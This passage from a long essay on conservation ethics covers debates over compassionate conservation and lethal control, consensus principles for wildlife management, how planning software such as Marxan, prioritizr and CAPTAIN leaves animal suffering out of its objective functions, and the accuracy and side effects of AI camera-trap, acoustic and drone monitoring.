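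Another group of critics distrusts compassion altogether. Andrea Griffin and colleagues argued in 2020 that it makes people favour a few animals over many, and animals they can picture over those they can't. Batavia, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion as a Source of Moral Understanding in Conservation*, trace this distrust of emotion to an old, gendered convention. Even if they are right about its origin, the bias that Griffin and colleagues describe may be real. The public argument over Rakiura may be an example, since people largely ignored the rats and possums.

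Coghlan and Cardilini answer that people can discipline their compassion without suppressing it. They point to the Australians who learned in the 1990s how the state had taken Indigenous children from their parents. Compassion helped start the push for better policy and sustain it against critics who dismissed it as sentiment. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to remove feeling from policy, but it doesn't settle how much people's feeling for a cat should count when nobody feels the same grief for the rats.

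### Suffering that people did not cause

If wild animals matter as much as the movement says, why should people leave them to starve or be eaten? Proponents usually deny that people have a duty to interfere with evolutionary processes, and the 2020 paper describes harm, pain and death as integral to life. Coghlan and Cardilini, though sympathetic, concede that this needs more argument, since anyone would help a human attacked by a predator. Proponents could borrow Donaldson and Kymlicka's idea that wild animals form sovereign communities, but they would then have to explain why that sovereignty protects a predator that people introduced as well as the prey already there.

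Their critics have a similar problem. Driscoll and Watson count the suffering that introduced predators cause, but set aside the suffering that native predators cause because they consider it part of natural evolution. The 2020 authors reasonably ask why it should matter to a bird whether the cat that catches it is native. A critic whose real concern is extinction can answer that native predators seldom threaten to wipe out their prey. But that returns the argument to species, and means the appeal to suffering supported the critics' case less than it seemed to.

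### Reintroductions, islands and the people who live with wildlife

Many critics fear that compassionate conservation would rule out the methods that have brought species back, but this is only partly true of reintroduction. Proponents have praised a project that used guardian dogs to help return bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, to the wild. Bekoff and a co-author prefer natural recovery but would consider reintroduction if managers accounted for its full effect on the animals they move. Proponents object more strongly to captive breeding. Bekoff wants people to reduce or end it, and the 2018 authors object to breeding animals as "practice prey" for captive predators awaiting release.

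The fear is better founded for islands, because removing introduced mammals from an island usually means killing all of them. The 2020 paper responds that removals can also do damage, citing an eradication that harmed a World Heritage island. It also proposes a larger change of view, in which people ask what they would learn by accepting feral cats as part of biodiversity. On Rakiura, accepting the cats would probably mean losing the pukunui. Anyone who disputes this would need to name a method that would have kept both.

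Harm to people gets less attention than it deserves. Just Conservation's *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation* (2019) calls for an equal focus on people who depend on wild resources. Wallach and her 2020 co-authors cite surveys in which people who supported animal rights also tended to support human rights. This helps answer the charge of misanthropy, but it doesn't address the losses of a farmer whose crops elephants have eaten. Coghlan and Cardilini admit that they don't know how to settle cases where non-lethal measures have failed, such as kangaroos that cause road accidents.

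### Eight arguments for killing

Allen and colleagues (2025) make the broadest recent defence of killing in *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing*. They use each of eight ethical frameworks, including several that opponents of killing often invoke, to argue that some killing is permissible. They don't endorse any one of the eight, and they conclude that intentional killing is not categorically unethical.

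The consequentialist argument is that people should minimise suffering while maintaining welfare, and that killing some animals sometimes does this, so killing is sometimes permissible. Whether killing achieves this in a given case depends on the facts, as the calculations for Rakiura showed.

Allen and colleagues' argument from animal rights is more surprising because it uses Tom Regan's own "miniride" principle, which holds that the rights of the many override the rights of the few when all would be equally harmed. In Regan's example, 51 miners are trapped, and rescuers may kill one to save the other 50. Allen and colleagues conclude that people may kill a small number of rats on an island to save a larger number of seabirds.

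But when they write the argument out, their first premise is only that people may kill some animals if this prevents the death and suffering of many more. That premise would also allow the doctor to harvest the organs, which no rights theorist accepts. Regan meant his principle for choosing between harms to victims whose claims conflict, and he didn't think it justified killing one animal whenever that would improve the overall outcome. He also held that animals can't violate rights, since they aren't moral agents. A rights theorist could therefore say that the rats don't wrong the birds, but that the poisoner would wrong the rats.

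Some of the other arguments prove too much or too little:

- From care ethics, they reason that nobody has a caring relationship with all animals, and so people may kill some or even most of them. Most people have no such relationship with a stranger in another city either.
- From social contract theory, they reason that self-interested contractors would protect only rational beings. Infants aren't rational, so the theory needs repair before anyone relies on it to exclude animals.
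- From environmental ethics, they derive permission to kill whenever it supports an ecosystem's health or makes no difference to it. The last clause would permit shooting a common bird for no reason at all.

The virtue argument is better, because a person who refused to end an animal's hopeless suffering might well be acting badly. The paper argues successfully against an absolute ban on killing, but it does little to weaken the movement's presumption against killing, because eight theories that each permit some killing may permit it in different cases.

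### Seven principles that both camps can use

Managers have to make decisions before this dispute is settled. In 2015, 20 experts met in Vancouver for two days to agree on rules for controlling wildlife, by lethal or other means. *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control* (Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues, 2017) presents the result. People from both sides of the dispute signed it. Liv Baker later co-wrote the personhood paper, Sandra Baker co-wrote the reply by Johnson and colleagues, and Gregg Howald worked for Island Conservation, which uses poison against introduced animals.

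The principles are brief, so a manager has to work out what evidence would satisfy each one.

1. Begin by changing the human practices that cause the conflict. The manager should record what people have changed, or why no change would be enough. This is close to "peaceful coexistence", and Johnson and colleagues also want any harmful intervention to go with work on its human causes.
2. Show that the animals are doing significant harm to people, property, livelihoods, ecosystems or other animals. This takes figures for the harm itself, such as adult birds lost each season. Both camps can ask for them, though they may disagree about what counts as harm to an ecosystem.
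3. Set a clear, achievable objective, measure the outcome, and adapt the plan to what the monitoring shows. A tally of dead animals isn't an outcome. Johnson and colleagues reject targets of that kind, and the 2018 authors complain of culls that nobody monitored.
4. Choose methods that predictably do the least harm to the fewest animals. The evidence would include how long animals take to die or recover, how often the method injures them, and how many non-target animals it affects. Opponents of all killing can accept this as a way to rank methods, but they will deny that the gentlest lethal method is therefore permissible.
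5. Take account of community values as well as scientific, technical and practical information. A manager could use surveys and meetings that include the people who bear the costs. Both camps can support the consultation, but a believer in animal rights won't think a majority can vote those rights away.
6. Make the action part of a systematic long-term plan. It should say what happens after the first operation, who pays, and how managers will stop the problem from returning. Everyone has a reason to want this, since a cull that fails may have to go on indefinitely.
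7. Decide on the specifics of the situation, whatever label the animals carry. The case for action should still make sense after someone deletes words such as "pest" and "overabundant". Johnson and colleagues agree that being non-native is never enough to justify harming an animal.

The Fur-Bearers' *Ethical wildlife control* turns the list into seven questions to ask before any control begins. Moneagle (2023) writes in *From Canada to Scotland* that the principles have since gained recognition in wildlife management policy.

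People who agree on the principles still disagree about killing. In Animal People Forum's *Rather Than Kill Animals “Softly,” Don’t Kill Them At All*, Bekoff praised the principles as essential guidance but called for a moratorium on killing, which he expects would force people to invent alternatives. A moratorium might do so over a decade or two, but a species with three breeding seasons left might not survive that long.

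The Rakiura operation does well on the second and third principles, with its bird counts and numerical targets, but badly on the fourth, because so little is known about what the poisoned animals experienced. Even supporters of the drop could have asked for that information, though opponents would want it more.

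## Writing the goal into the software: how optimisation leaves out animal suffering

To plan a programme with optimisation software, a manager has to express the programme's goal as a formula, called the objective function. The software then searches for the plan that makes the value of this function as large or as small as possible. The manager can also set constraints that every acceptable plan must meet. Anything left out of both the objective function and the constraints has no effect on the result. The standard formulas in four well-known planning methods (Marxan, prioritizr, project prioritisation and CAPTAIN) cover species, area and money, but have no term for how animals die.

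### Choosing the cheapest set of sites

Planners who choose sites for reserves or other conservation work usually divide the region into small planning units. They estimate what each unit would cost and how much it holds of each "feature", which is usually a species or a habitat. Marxan, long the most widely used program for this job, looks for a cheap set of units that meets a target for every feature. prioritizr, a package for the R programming language, can solve much the same problem, which prioritizr's *add_min_set_objective* writes as:

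minimise Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢcᵢ*, subject to Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢrᵢⱼ* ≥ *Tⱼ* for every feature *j*.

In this formula, *xᵢ* is 1 if the plan includes unit *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *cᵢ* is the unit's cost, *rᵢⱼ* is the amount of feature *j* in the unit, and *Tⱼ* is the target for that feature. The left-hand part adds up the cost of the chosen units, and the condition requires those units to hold enough of every species.

In an invented example, a program must find the cheapest way to protect at least 50 breeding pairs of a seabird across three headlands. Headland A costs 5 and holds 40 pairs, B costs 3 and holds 25, and C costs 4 and holds 30. No headland is enough alone. A and B together hold 65 pairs for 8, A and C hold 70 for 9, and B and C hold 55 for 7, so the program picks B and C. If all three have rats, and the money pays for fences on A and B but poison on C, the program still picks B and C, because the poison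 enters the formula only through its price. Fencing A and B would cost one unit more but protect ten more pairs without poisoning any animals.

Marxan's formula is a little looser. Its manual lists the cost of the reserves, the length of their boundaries, penalties for missing a feature's target, and a penalty tied to a cost threshold. A Marxan plan can therefore miss a target and incur the penalty, whereas prioritizr's version always meets every target. Marxan also searches differently. It makes many random changes to a set of sites, and early in the search it keeps some that make the plan worse so as not to get stuck. According to prioritizr's *Package overview*, that package uses exact algorithms, which can find the best plan or show how far a plan might be from the best. But the formula defines which plan is best, so a better search can't make up for a missing term.

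Planners use these tools on a very large scale. *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* applied the minimum-cost formula to the whole ocean, divided into 145,894 planning units. *Comprehensive and representative conservation planning for biodiversity of ice‐free Antarctica* used a related formula and gave every species group a weight of 1 because it considered them all equally important for protecting biodiversity. This value judgement is stated openly, and anyone who disagrees can change the number. Judgements that have no number are harder to notice. According to WetlandInfo, a Queensland government site, Marxan reports the objective value, cost, number of planning units, boundary length, missed targets, shortfall and penalty after each run. A manager could read all of these results without learning that a plan depended on poison.

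### Ranking projects by value for money

Sometimes the choice is between projects instead of places. Project prioritisation gives each project the score

benefit × chance of success ÷ cost,

and the manager funds projects from the top of the list until the money runs out. The benefit is often the rise in a species' chance of survival. Suppose that trapping would raise that chance by 0.5 if it worked, has a 0.8 chance of working, and costs $2 million. It scores 0.2 per million dollars. If poison offers the same benefit and the same chance of success for $1 million, it scores 0.4 and ranks twice as high.

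Leaving suffering out isn't neutral, because each of these formulas rewards low cost. When the method that hurts animals more is also cheaper, the formula will favour it. Crueller methods aren't always cheaper, because a fence that lasts thirty years may cost less than thirty years of poisoning.

### Rewarding a program for the species that survive

Marxan and prioritizr normally produce one plan for one set of data, whereas reinforcement learning can produce a policy, a rule for what to do as conditions change. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, describe it as learning a decision policy from direct interaction with an environment. In conservation that environment is normally a simulation, because the program may fail thousands of times as it learns, and those failures would be unacceptable in real ecosystems.

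CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence) is a program that learns which areas to protect. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) trained it on simulated landscapes in which species grow, spread and die as human disturbance increases and the climate warms. At each step, a neural network receives survey data and picks an area to protect, if the budget allows. The reward, given at the end of the simulation, is the total value of the species that have not gone extinct. The training algorithm makes random changes to the network, runs whole simulations with each version, and shifts the network towards the changes that produced higher rewards.

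Giving every species the same value trains the network to prevent as many extinctions as possible. With full surveys at every step, the network protected 26 per cent more species on average than random choice did. With simpler, less accurate records of the kind volunteers collect, the figure was 24.9 per cent.

The developers also tried other rewards, and the results show how closely an optimiser follows the reward it is given. When they rewarded the amount of land protected, the program bought the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6 per cent more cells than random choice did, but lost 13.6 per cent more species. Protected area was therefore a poor proxy for biodiversity here, though it seems a reasonable one and governments have set international targets for it.

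Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan. When both programs spent the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of 250 simulations. When they protected one area per step, it did better in 77.2 per cent. On real data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, CAPTAIN protected at least a tenth of every species' range in 68 per cent of its runs, and Marxan did so in at most 2 per cent. CAPTAIN's developers ran these tests, and they had to give Marxan a fixed budget, although it is normally used to find the cheapest way to meet a target. The results are good evidence that CAPTAIN works, but weaker evidence about how far it outperforms Marxan at that task.

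Two successors appeared in 2026. In one of them, *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues replaced the training algorithm and tested the program on New Zealand marine data for 583 species. They counted species by category on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's ranking of extinction risk. Without protection, the simulation ended with 60 species Critically Endangered and 12 Endangered. The original algorithm, choosing 1,000 cells at a time, cut these to 5 and 4. Choosing 50 at a time left no species Endangered with either algorithm, so the smaller steps explain most of the improvement. The new algorithm's main advantage was that it trained in about 19 hours rather than 58. All these outcomes are simulated and come from single training runs.

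The other successor, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, plans the restoration of damaged land. Its reward is

*w*₁ × carbon + *w*₂ × biodiversity + *w*₃ × budget,

where the weights *w* express how much each goal matters and the budget part is larger when the plan costs less. The developers trained five versions with different weights and ran each on 100 simulations of 500 species. With no weight on biodiversity, 30 per cent of species ended at lower risk of extinction. A weight of only 0.1, with 0.4 on carbon, was enough to bring this above 70 per cent, and putting all of that 0.5 on biodiversity did little better. The carbon gain fell only slightly at first, though it more than halved, from 24 to 11 per cent, once carbon had no weight at all.

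This is the closest published parallel to leaving out suffering. The version without a biodiversity term had nothing in its goal that favoured, among sites of similar value for carbon, the ones where species would recover. A small weight on suffering might likewise avoid a great deal of it with little loss on the other measures, but only if there are humane plans that are nearly as good by those measures. Where the humane option is much worse for the species, a small weight will not change which plan is chosen.

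### How an animal appears in the formula

An animal can enter these formulas as a unit of abundance, a threat to another species, or a cost. The seabirds on the headlands are units of abundance. The rats are a threat, because they lower the seabirds' chance of survival, and removing them is a cost. In their restoration paper, Silvestro and colleagues list invasive species removal among the expenses that a more accurate cost estimate would include.

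The same paper's rule for population change shows where an animal's death goes. The number of individuals of a species in a cell at the next step is

*N* × (1 − *Sδ*) × *G* + *I*,

up to the most the cell can hold. *N* is the present number, *δ* is the level of disturbance, *S* is the species' sensitivity to it, *G* is the growth rate, and *I* is the number arriving from other cells. The product *Sδ* is the share that dies. For now the developers apply this rule to organisms that stay put, such as plants, so nothing in the model suffers. But ecologists describe animal populations with equations of much the same form, and a death in seconds and a death over two days both reduce *N* by one.

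The biodiversity reward also gives individuals a value. It depends on the fraction of each species' population that lives in restored cells, with a weight of 1 for species of Least Concern and 64 for Critically Endangered species. Within a risk category, one more individual in a restored cell therefore adds an amount inversely proportional to the size of its species' population. Callicott proposed the same rule for deer in 1980. The developers chose the weights to reduce extinction, not as a theory of what a plant or animal is worth, but a program that follows them acts as Callicott recommended in his early work.

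Two plans with the same species outcomes and the same cost therefore get the same score, however the animals die. This is reasonable when the choice of site leaves the choice of method open. Choosing which forest to protect kills nothing directly, and when a programme does involve killing, laws and ethics committees can control the methods separately. On Rakiura, the site did not leave the method open, because ground work could not cover enough of the dotterels' breeding habitat. If software selects a remote mountain range for rat control, that choice may commit the programme to aerial poison before any committee meets.

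The mathematics allows a welfare term. CAPTAIN's users can redefine the reward, and prioritizr has general functions for adding linear constraints and penalties and can assign different actions to different places. A planner could supply the expected hours of suffering for each combination of place and method, just as planners already supply costs. What people put into the formulas depends on what they think they are planning for. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) calls for planners to optimise environmental, social and economic sustainability together, and gives changes in population abundance and land use as example measures of results. An animal's suffering doesn't obviously fit under any of these three kinds of sustainability.

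### What a percentage point of survival is worth

An invented example shows the effect of leaving animal suffering out of the goal. Rats threaten a seabird colony, and a manager can use poison or traps. Either method would kill 5,000 rats at the same cost, but traps work more slowly, so the colony would lose more eggs. Poison raises the colony's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and traps raise it by 32, but each poisoned rat suffers severely for 48 hours, compared with 3 minutes for each trapped rat.

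The poison causes 5,000 × 48 = 240,000 hours of suffering. The traps cause 5,000 × 3 minutes, which is 250 hours. To compare the methods on one scale, let *p* be the number of hours of severe suffering that the manager would accept for one more percentage point of survival. The scores are then

poison: 40 − 240,000/*p*
traps: 32 − 250/*p*.

Poison and traps rank equally when 8 extra points are worth 239,750 extra hours, which makes *p* about 30,000. Poison ranks above traps only when *p* is higher than that.

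| Hours accepted per percentage point | Score for poison | Score for traps | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (suffering left out) | 40 | 32 | Poison |
| 50,000 | 35.2 | 32.0 | Poison |
| 30,000 | 32.0 | 32.0 | Almost a tie |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | 32.0 | Traps |

The top row shows what the standard formulas compute. A manager who leaves suffering out gives it a weight of zero. Poison would then rank first even if its advantage were a tenth of a percentage point and the rats took a month to die.

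The figure of 30,000 hours is easier to judge in rats. It equals about 625 rats poisoned for each percentage point. Someone who would accept at most 100 such deaths for a point should choose the traps, and someone who would accept up to 1,000 should choose the poison. People whose limits differ widely can still agree on the method if their limits are all above 625 or all below it.

The threshold depends on the estimates. If the poison's real advantage is 4 points instead of 8, *p* has to reach about 60,000 before poison is the better choice. If the rats suffer for 12 hours instead of 48, *p* only has to reach about 7,500. The manager can therefore also use the calculation to work out what to measure before deciding.

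The example also ignores the life each rat loses. That loss makes no difference between two methods that kill 5,000 rats each, but it matters a great deal when comparing either method with doing nothing. Also left out are the deaths the rats would otherwise have had, and the deaths of any chicks they eat during the trapping. If 2,000 more chicks were eaten and each suffered for an hour, the line would move only from about 29,970 hours to 29,720, but it could move much further in a colony where rats eat chicks slowly and in large numbers.

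### A price, a limit or a choice for a person

The formula with *p* is one possible repair, a weighted welfare term. It assumes that someone can measure suffering (how people score it comes later), that hours of suffering add up across animals, and that enough survival can make up for any amount of suffering. The second assumption is bigger than it looks, because it treats 48 hours of suffering for one rat as no worse than three minutes each for 960 rats. Many people would say it is much worse. Regan's followers would reject any trade of suffering for survival.

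A weighted term for suffering also fails when the data behind it are poor. CAPTAIN selected cheap land when its developers rewarded area, and a program that minimised recorded suffering would similarly favour methods whose harm goes unobserved. If poisoned rats died underground, for example, their suffering would go unrecorded and poisoning would score as more humane than it is. One warning sign is a plan whose suffering score improves mainly because it uses methods with less monitoring.

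Alternatively, the manager can set a hard limit, for instance that no method may cause an animal more than an hour of severe suffering. In prioritizr's terms, this is a constraint, which rules plans out, whereas a weighted term is a penalty, which only makes them less attractive. Quintero Ossa and colleagues treat their protection budget as a constraint outside the reward, so the program can't overspend however many species it might save. A limit on suffering would work the same way. It suits people who think some methods are wrong whatever they achieve, and it is much easier to check than a penalty's weight.

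In the invented example, the limit rules out poison and leaves the traps, which lowers the colony's survival by 8 points compared with poison. The limit would still rule out poison if the traps raised survival by only 5 points, and the loss would then be 35 points. If no effective method passes, the program will report that no acceptable plan exists or take no action. Methods that take one minute and 59 minutes both pass, so the program again gives no weight to the difference in suffering and picks whichever is cheaper. Because the limit applies to each animal, it does not restrict how many animals die. A cap on total hours of suffering would fix that but would allow a few animals to suffer terribly.

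The manager can also leave suffering out of the formula and show estimates of it to whoever makes the decision. In structured decision-making, people list their objectives, estimate how each option would perform on each, and then discuss which losses they will accept. For the seabird colony, a table of these estimates would have rows for survival, cost, deaths and hours of suffering. Nobody has to decide in advance how much suffering should count against the other objectives. This approach assumes that the decision-maker has the time to read the table and the authority to reject the cheapest plan.

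If the software finds the cheapest plans first and shows a person only the best ten, all ten may use poison and differ only in their flight paths. prioritizr's *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* describes a better procedure for other goals. The planner varies the penalty, produces a plan at each setting, and measures every plan against every criterion before choosing one. For suffering, this would mean running the program with *p* at, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours and showing what changes. If every candidate still uses the same method, either the case for that method is very strong or someone left the alternatives out of the data.

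CAPTAIN's developers have proposed something similar for conflicts between people. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose adding local people's preferences to the reward. Because averaging opposed preferences can produce a compromise that satisfies nobody, they would look for plans that satisfy the least satisfied group as much as possible. Where no plan suits everyone, they would offer several for people to debate. They haven't yet tested this with real communities. All the feedback comes from humans, so the rats' suffering would count only if some group raised it. Whose values should set the weights is a separate question.

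Combining these repairs is sensible for most programmes. A limit can exclude methods that almost nobody would defend when an alternative exists. Among the remaining methods, the manager can vary the weight given to animal suffering, find the value at which the ranking changes, and show that figure to the people who decide. They may still choose the poison, but they will have to say that one percentage point of the colony's survival outweighs the suffering of 625 poisoned rats.

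## Monitoring animals with AI: what it detects and what it costs them

Managers need numbers for the planning formulas, such as how many seabirds nest on each headland, and they get them by watching or listening to animals. AI has made this much cheaper, but the software makes mistakes, and the equipment can frighten or injure the animals it records.

### Naming the animal in a photograph

Camera traps are automatic cameras like those on Rakiura, and most software processes their pictures in two stages. First, MegaDetector, an openly released program now in its sixth version, marks any animal, person or vehicle and sets the empty pictures aside. A second program then names the animal. The first stage works in most places because finding an animal is much the same task everywhere, even though species differ by region.

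The first stage alone can save a lot of work. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) reports that in the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area, in northern Australia, MegaDetector cut the number of pictures needing review from 925,088 to 172,290 and the processing time from six months to two. People still check the results, and the rangers now spend more of their time identifying species.

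Naming an animal's species is harder than detecting the animal. SpeciesNet, Google's program for this, has more than 2,000 labels. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), it filters its answers by the country where the picture was taken and gives a genus, family or broader group when it is uncertain. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports results from camera-trap projects that the developers had kept out of the training data. SpeciesNet detected 99.4 per cent of the pictures with animals in them. It named a species 83 per cent of the time and was right in 94.5 per cent of those cases, so it named the correct species for about 78 per cent of the animals.

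An independent test in Britain produced lower figures. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, used 20,212 pictures from a volunteer project and removed every sequence that overlapped with his own training data. SpeciesNet identified 59.0 per cent correctly, and DeepFaune, a European program, 56.5 per cent. Much of the shortfall came from broad labels, since DeepFaune's only label for squirrels is "squirrel" and SpeciesNet often returned "rabbit and hare family". When Fergus accepted the broader groups that DeepFaune uses, its score rose to 91.4 per cent and SpeciesNet's to 73.4. He also retrained DeepFaune on 28 British categories, and two retrained versions identified 88.8 and 90.6 per cent correctly without the broader groups. Retraining on a tenth of the pictures, about 150 per category, worked about as well as using all of them.

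Whether the label "squirrel" is precise enough depends on the decision. British law protects the red squirrel and lists the grey as invasive, so anyone controlling greys has to tell them apart. Fergus's test contained only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and the newer retrained program labelled all three as grey. Three pictures are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that an average of 90 per cent is weak evidence of performance on the rarest species. The older version reported animals in 848 of 2,857 empty pictures, most often a cat, and only 62 per cent of all its cat reports were correct.

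### Accuracy at a new site

Programs often do worse at new sites because a fixed camera keeps photographing the same background, and the software can learn to associate that background with the species. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that a program trained on pictures from the United States scored only 81.8 per cent on Canadian pictures of the same species. Another scored 90 per cent at 227 camera stations in Gabon that were new to it. Varied training pictures help, as in AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025), where a program for bighorn sheep did about as well at new sites within a region as at its training sites once its training pictures had enough different backgrounds.

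A fixed camera records different animals and vegetation as the seasons change. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general species-recognition model, on 546 cameras. Given the species to expect at each camera, it scored above 90 per cent at 161 of them but only 50 to 80 per cent at another 162. Retraining it on a camera's earlier pictures could make it worse at recognising species in later ones. Across a set of 20 cameras, average accuracy was 75.8 per cent before retraining, 53.2 per cent after simple retraining, and 82.2 per cent with a more careful method that allowed for rare species.

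A manager therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure. Someone needs to label a sample of pictures from the programme's own cameras, work out the errors for each species that matters, and repeat the check as conditions change.

AI labels can be useful for some purposes even when a few are wrong. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) describes a study in which maps of where mammals live were closely similar for most species whether they were based on AI or expert labels. A few wrong labels hardly change the map of a common animal. Errors matter more in the search for a rare one, because a single wrong label can send a team looking for a survivor that doesn't exist.

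Software analyses drone photographs in much the same way, though the animals appear smaller and the main task is usually to count them without counting any twice. Tags instead record an animal's position and sometimes its movements, which software can sort into behaviours such as resting and running.

### Listening for animals

Sound-recognition software usually turns a recording into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each pitch is over time, and classifies that image. Version 2.4 of BirdNET, the best-known program for birds, covers more than 6,000 species and analyses recordings in three-second windows. According to the University of Würzburg, a newer app, BirdNET Live, recognises 8,927 bird species and several hundred species of mammals, insects and amphibians on a phone with no internet connection.

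*A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, 2026) compared BirdNET version 2.4 with local experts on 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites. At a low confidence threshold of 0.1, 57 to 71 per cent of BirdNET's reports were correct, depending on the continent. It found only 24 per cent of the calls in Africa, compared with about half in Europe and North America, partly because it had no label for 16 per cent of the African species that the experts heard.

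Species lists were much less reliable than single reports. Outside Oceania, only 27 to 37 per cent of the species on BirdNET's list for a typical site were correctly detected even once. A single false report is enough to add a species to the list, so errors build up. For users who care mostly about avoiding false entries, the best confidence threshold was around 0.9.

### What BirdNET hears when a possum calls

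New Zealand wants to eradicate the brushtail possum, but the last few in an area are very hard to find. Audio recorders can help because they pick up calls from every direction, though birds also set off possum detectors.

*Cross-Model Confusion Mapping* (Ghobakhlou, Barzegartabrizi and Lai, 2026), a study from Auckland University of Technology, used BirdNET to identify birds whose calls are easily confused with those of possums. BirdNET has no label for possums, so it can only classify their calls as birds. Of 1,237 possum calls, it classed 222 as barn owls, nearly 130 as bicoloured wrens and 108 as yellow-bellied sapsuckers. The researchers collected recordings of these three birds and of the little owl, which also calls at night in New Zealand. They checked the recordings by hand, labelled them "not possum" and used them to replace a quarter of the other non-possum sounds in their training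 data. Examples that a program easily mistakes for its target are called hard negatives.

They then trained neural networks of five sizes with and without the hard negatives and tested them on unfamiliar recordings, including an hour of New Zealand forest at night with no possums in it. In that hour, the networks trained without the hard negatives raised between 280 and 957 false alarms, while the 14 reported networks trained with them raised between 0 and 19. Most birds in the forest were species missing from the hard negatives, so the networks had learned to reject more than four particular birds.

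The usual test, on held-out clips from the same sources as the training data, had not revealed this. In that test, training without the hard negatives gave the best score, 99 per cent, on a measure that balances false alarms against missed calls.

Two short clips with 16 possum calls between them tested whether the networks could still find possums. The researchers preferred a ten-layer network that raised no false alarms in the forest hour but found only 5 of the 16 calls. They had ranked the networks by

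calls found ÷ (1 + false alarms),

which gives this one a score of 5. A seven-layer network found 11 calls and raised five false alarms, so it scored only 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8.

The seven-layer network might well be the better choice for detecting the last possums in a place like South Westland. If every call had the same independent chance of detection, it would need three calls for a 95 per cent chance of reporting a possum, while the ten-layer network would need eight. With twenty recorders running for ten hours a night, the seven-layer network would produce about 1,000 five-second false alarms, which a person could listen to in under an hour and a half.

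All these rates are rough. The 16 calls come from two community recordings, and a network that raises no false alarms in one hour could still average up to three an hour. The researchers also chose their preferred network after seeing its results on these same recordings. They left out the morepork, New Zealand's native owl. They call for larger field trials.

### What the equipment does to the animals

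The best evidence concerns drones. *A meta-analysis of disturbance caused by drones on nesting birds* (Cantu de Leija, Mirzadi and colleagues, 2023) combined 31 results from 17 studies and found a small overall effect, with a log-odds ratio of −1.54, where zero would mean no effect. The 95 per cent interval runs from −2.83 to −0.26, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 17, and the studies differed a great deal. There was evidence of disturbance from lower flights, especially for birds that nest alone or off the ground, but no evidence of it from flights above 50 metres.

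A drone at 50 metres is too close for some species. *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones* reports on 1,492 flights over the Dutch Wadden Sea. In 7.4 per cent of them, more than a tenth of the birds took off. Sandwich and common terns took off when the drone was still more than 170 metres away, but cormorants and spoonbills let it come within about 5 metres. Cantu de Leija and colleagues, however, found that birds that nest in colonies on the ground, as terns do, were the only group that drones did not disturb at any height. Both results could be right, since a bird on eggs has a strong reason to stay, though staying doesn't show that it is calm.

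One study covered by the review *Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* recommends flying drones at least 60 metres above large African mammals, such as elephants and zebras, and keeping them 100 metres away horizontally. The review also finds that some species show physiological stress, and that little is known about the long-term effects of repeated flights. Fuller Lab's *Droning on about birds*, which summarises a review of nearly 200 studies, reports that researchers measure disturbance in such different ways that managers can't easily set limits.

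Drones may still disturb animals less than other survey methods. *A meta-analysis of the impact of drones on birds* notes that many of the 149 studies it reviews found less disturbance from drones than from ground counts or helicopters. It also found that a bird's chance of taking flight depends strongly on the drone's distance and speed, and on the bird's size and whether it is breeding.

Tagging usually harms an animal more than monitoring it from a distance, because someone has to catch it first. It may hurt itself in the trap, react badly to the anaesthetic, or die days later from muscle damage caused by the chase. Afterwards, a collar can rub, snag or become too tight as the animal grows. These risks depend heavily on the species and the method, so a manager should ask for injury and death rates from teams that have caught the same species in the same way, including deaths in the weeks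 after release.

Camera traps are much milder, but some animals notice the camera's flash, infrared light or sound, and people disturb the site when they change the batteries. Bait brings more animals to the camera, but it can also cause fights, spread disease or attract predators to a nest.

### Harm that AI can prevent

Software can sometimes make catching animals unnecessary. Each tiger has a unique stripe pattern, so a program can match photographs of the same tiger, and researchers can estimate numbers without tagging any. This doesn't work for species whose members look alike, and photographs can't show where an animal goes between cameras.

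Cameras can replace survey methods that kill insects. Digital Camera World's *Scientists have used AI-powered camera traps in the fight to save bees* describes solar-powered cameras that researchers at Oregon State University built from parts costing $100 to $200 per unit. They pointed the cameras at coloured platforms, which attract bees but offer no food, and took pictures during daylight for 18 days. The software discarded more than 90 per cent of the raw data as empty, and experts identified the bees in the rest. They found six species of bumblebee, close to what earlier surveys recorded in the area.

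The method still depends on experts, and it can't provide the specimens needed to tell apart species that look the same in a photograph. But the equipment is so cheap that a survey team hardly needs to know whether bees can suffer before it stops killing them to count them.

### Location data and the argument for animal privacy

Monitoring can also harm animals through what people do with the data. The collar data that rangers use to locate an elephant could also lead a poacher to it. *An expanded role for animal privacy and relational ethics* (Kaehrle, Rubel and Streiffer, 2025) describes how the charity Save the Elephants gives officials live positions but delays public release for several months. HerpMapper, a site for recording reptiles and amphibians, shows the public only the county of each sighting. Well-meaning people can also do damage. After birdwatchers shared the locations of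 owls, photographers shook or hit roost trees to make the birds open their eyes, and a pair of barred owls abandoned their nest after photographers repeatedly played them recorded calls.

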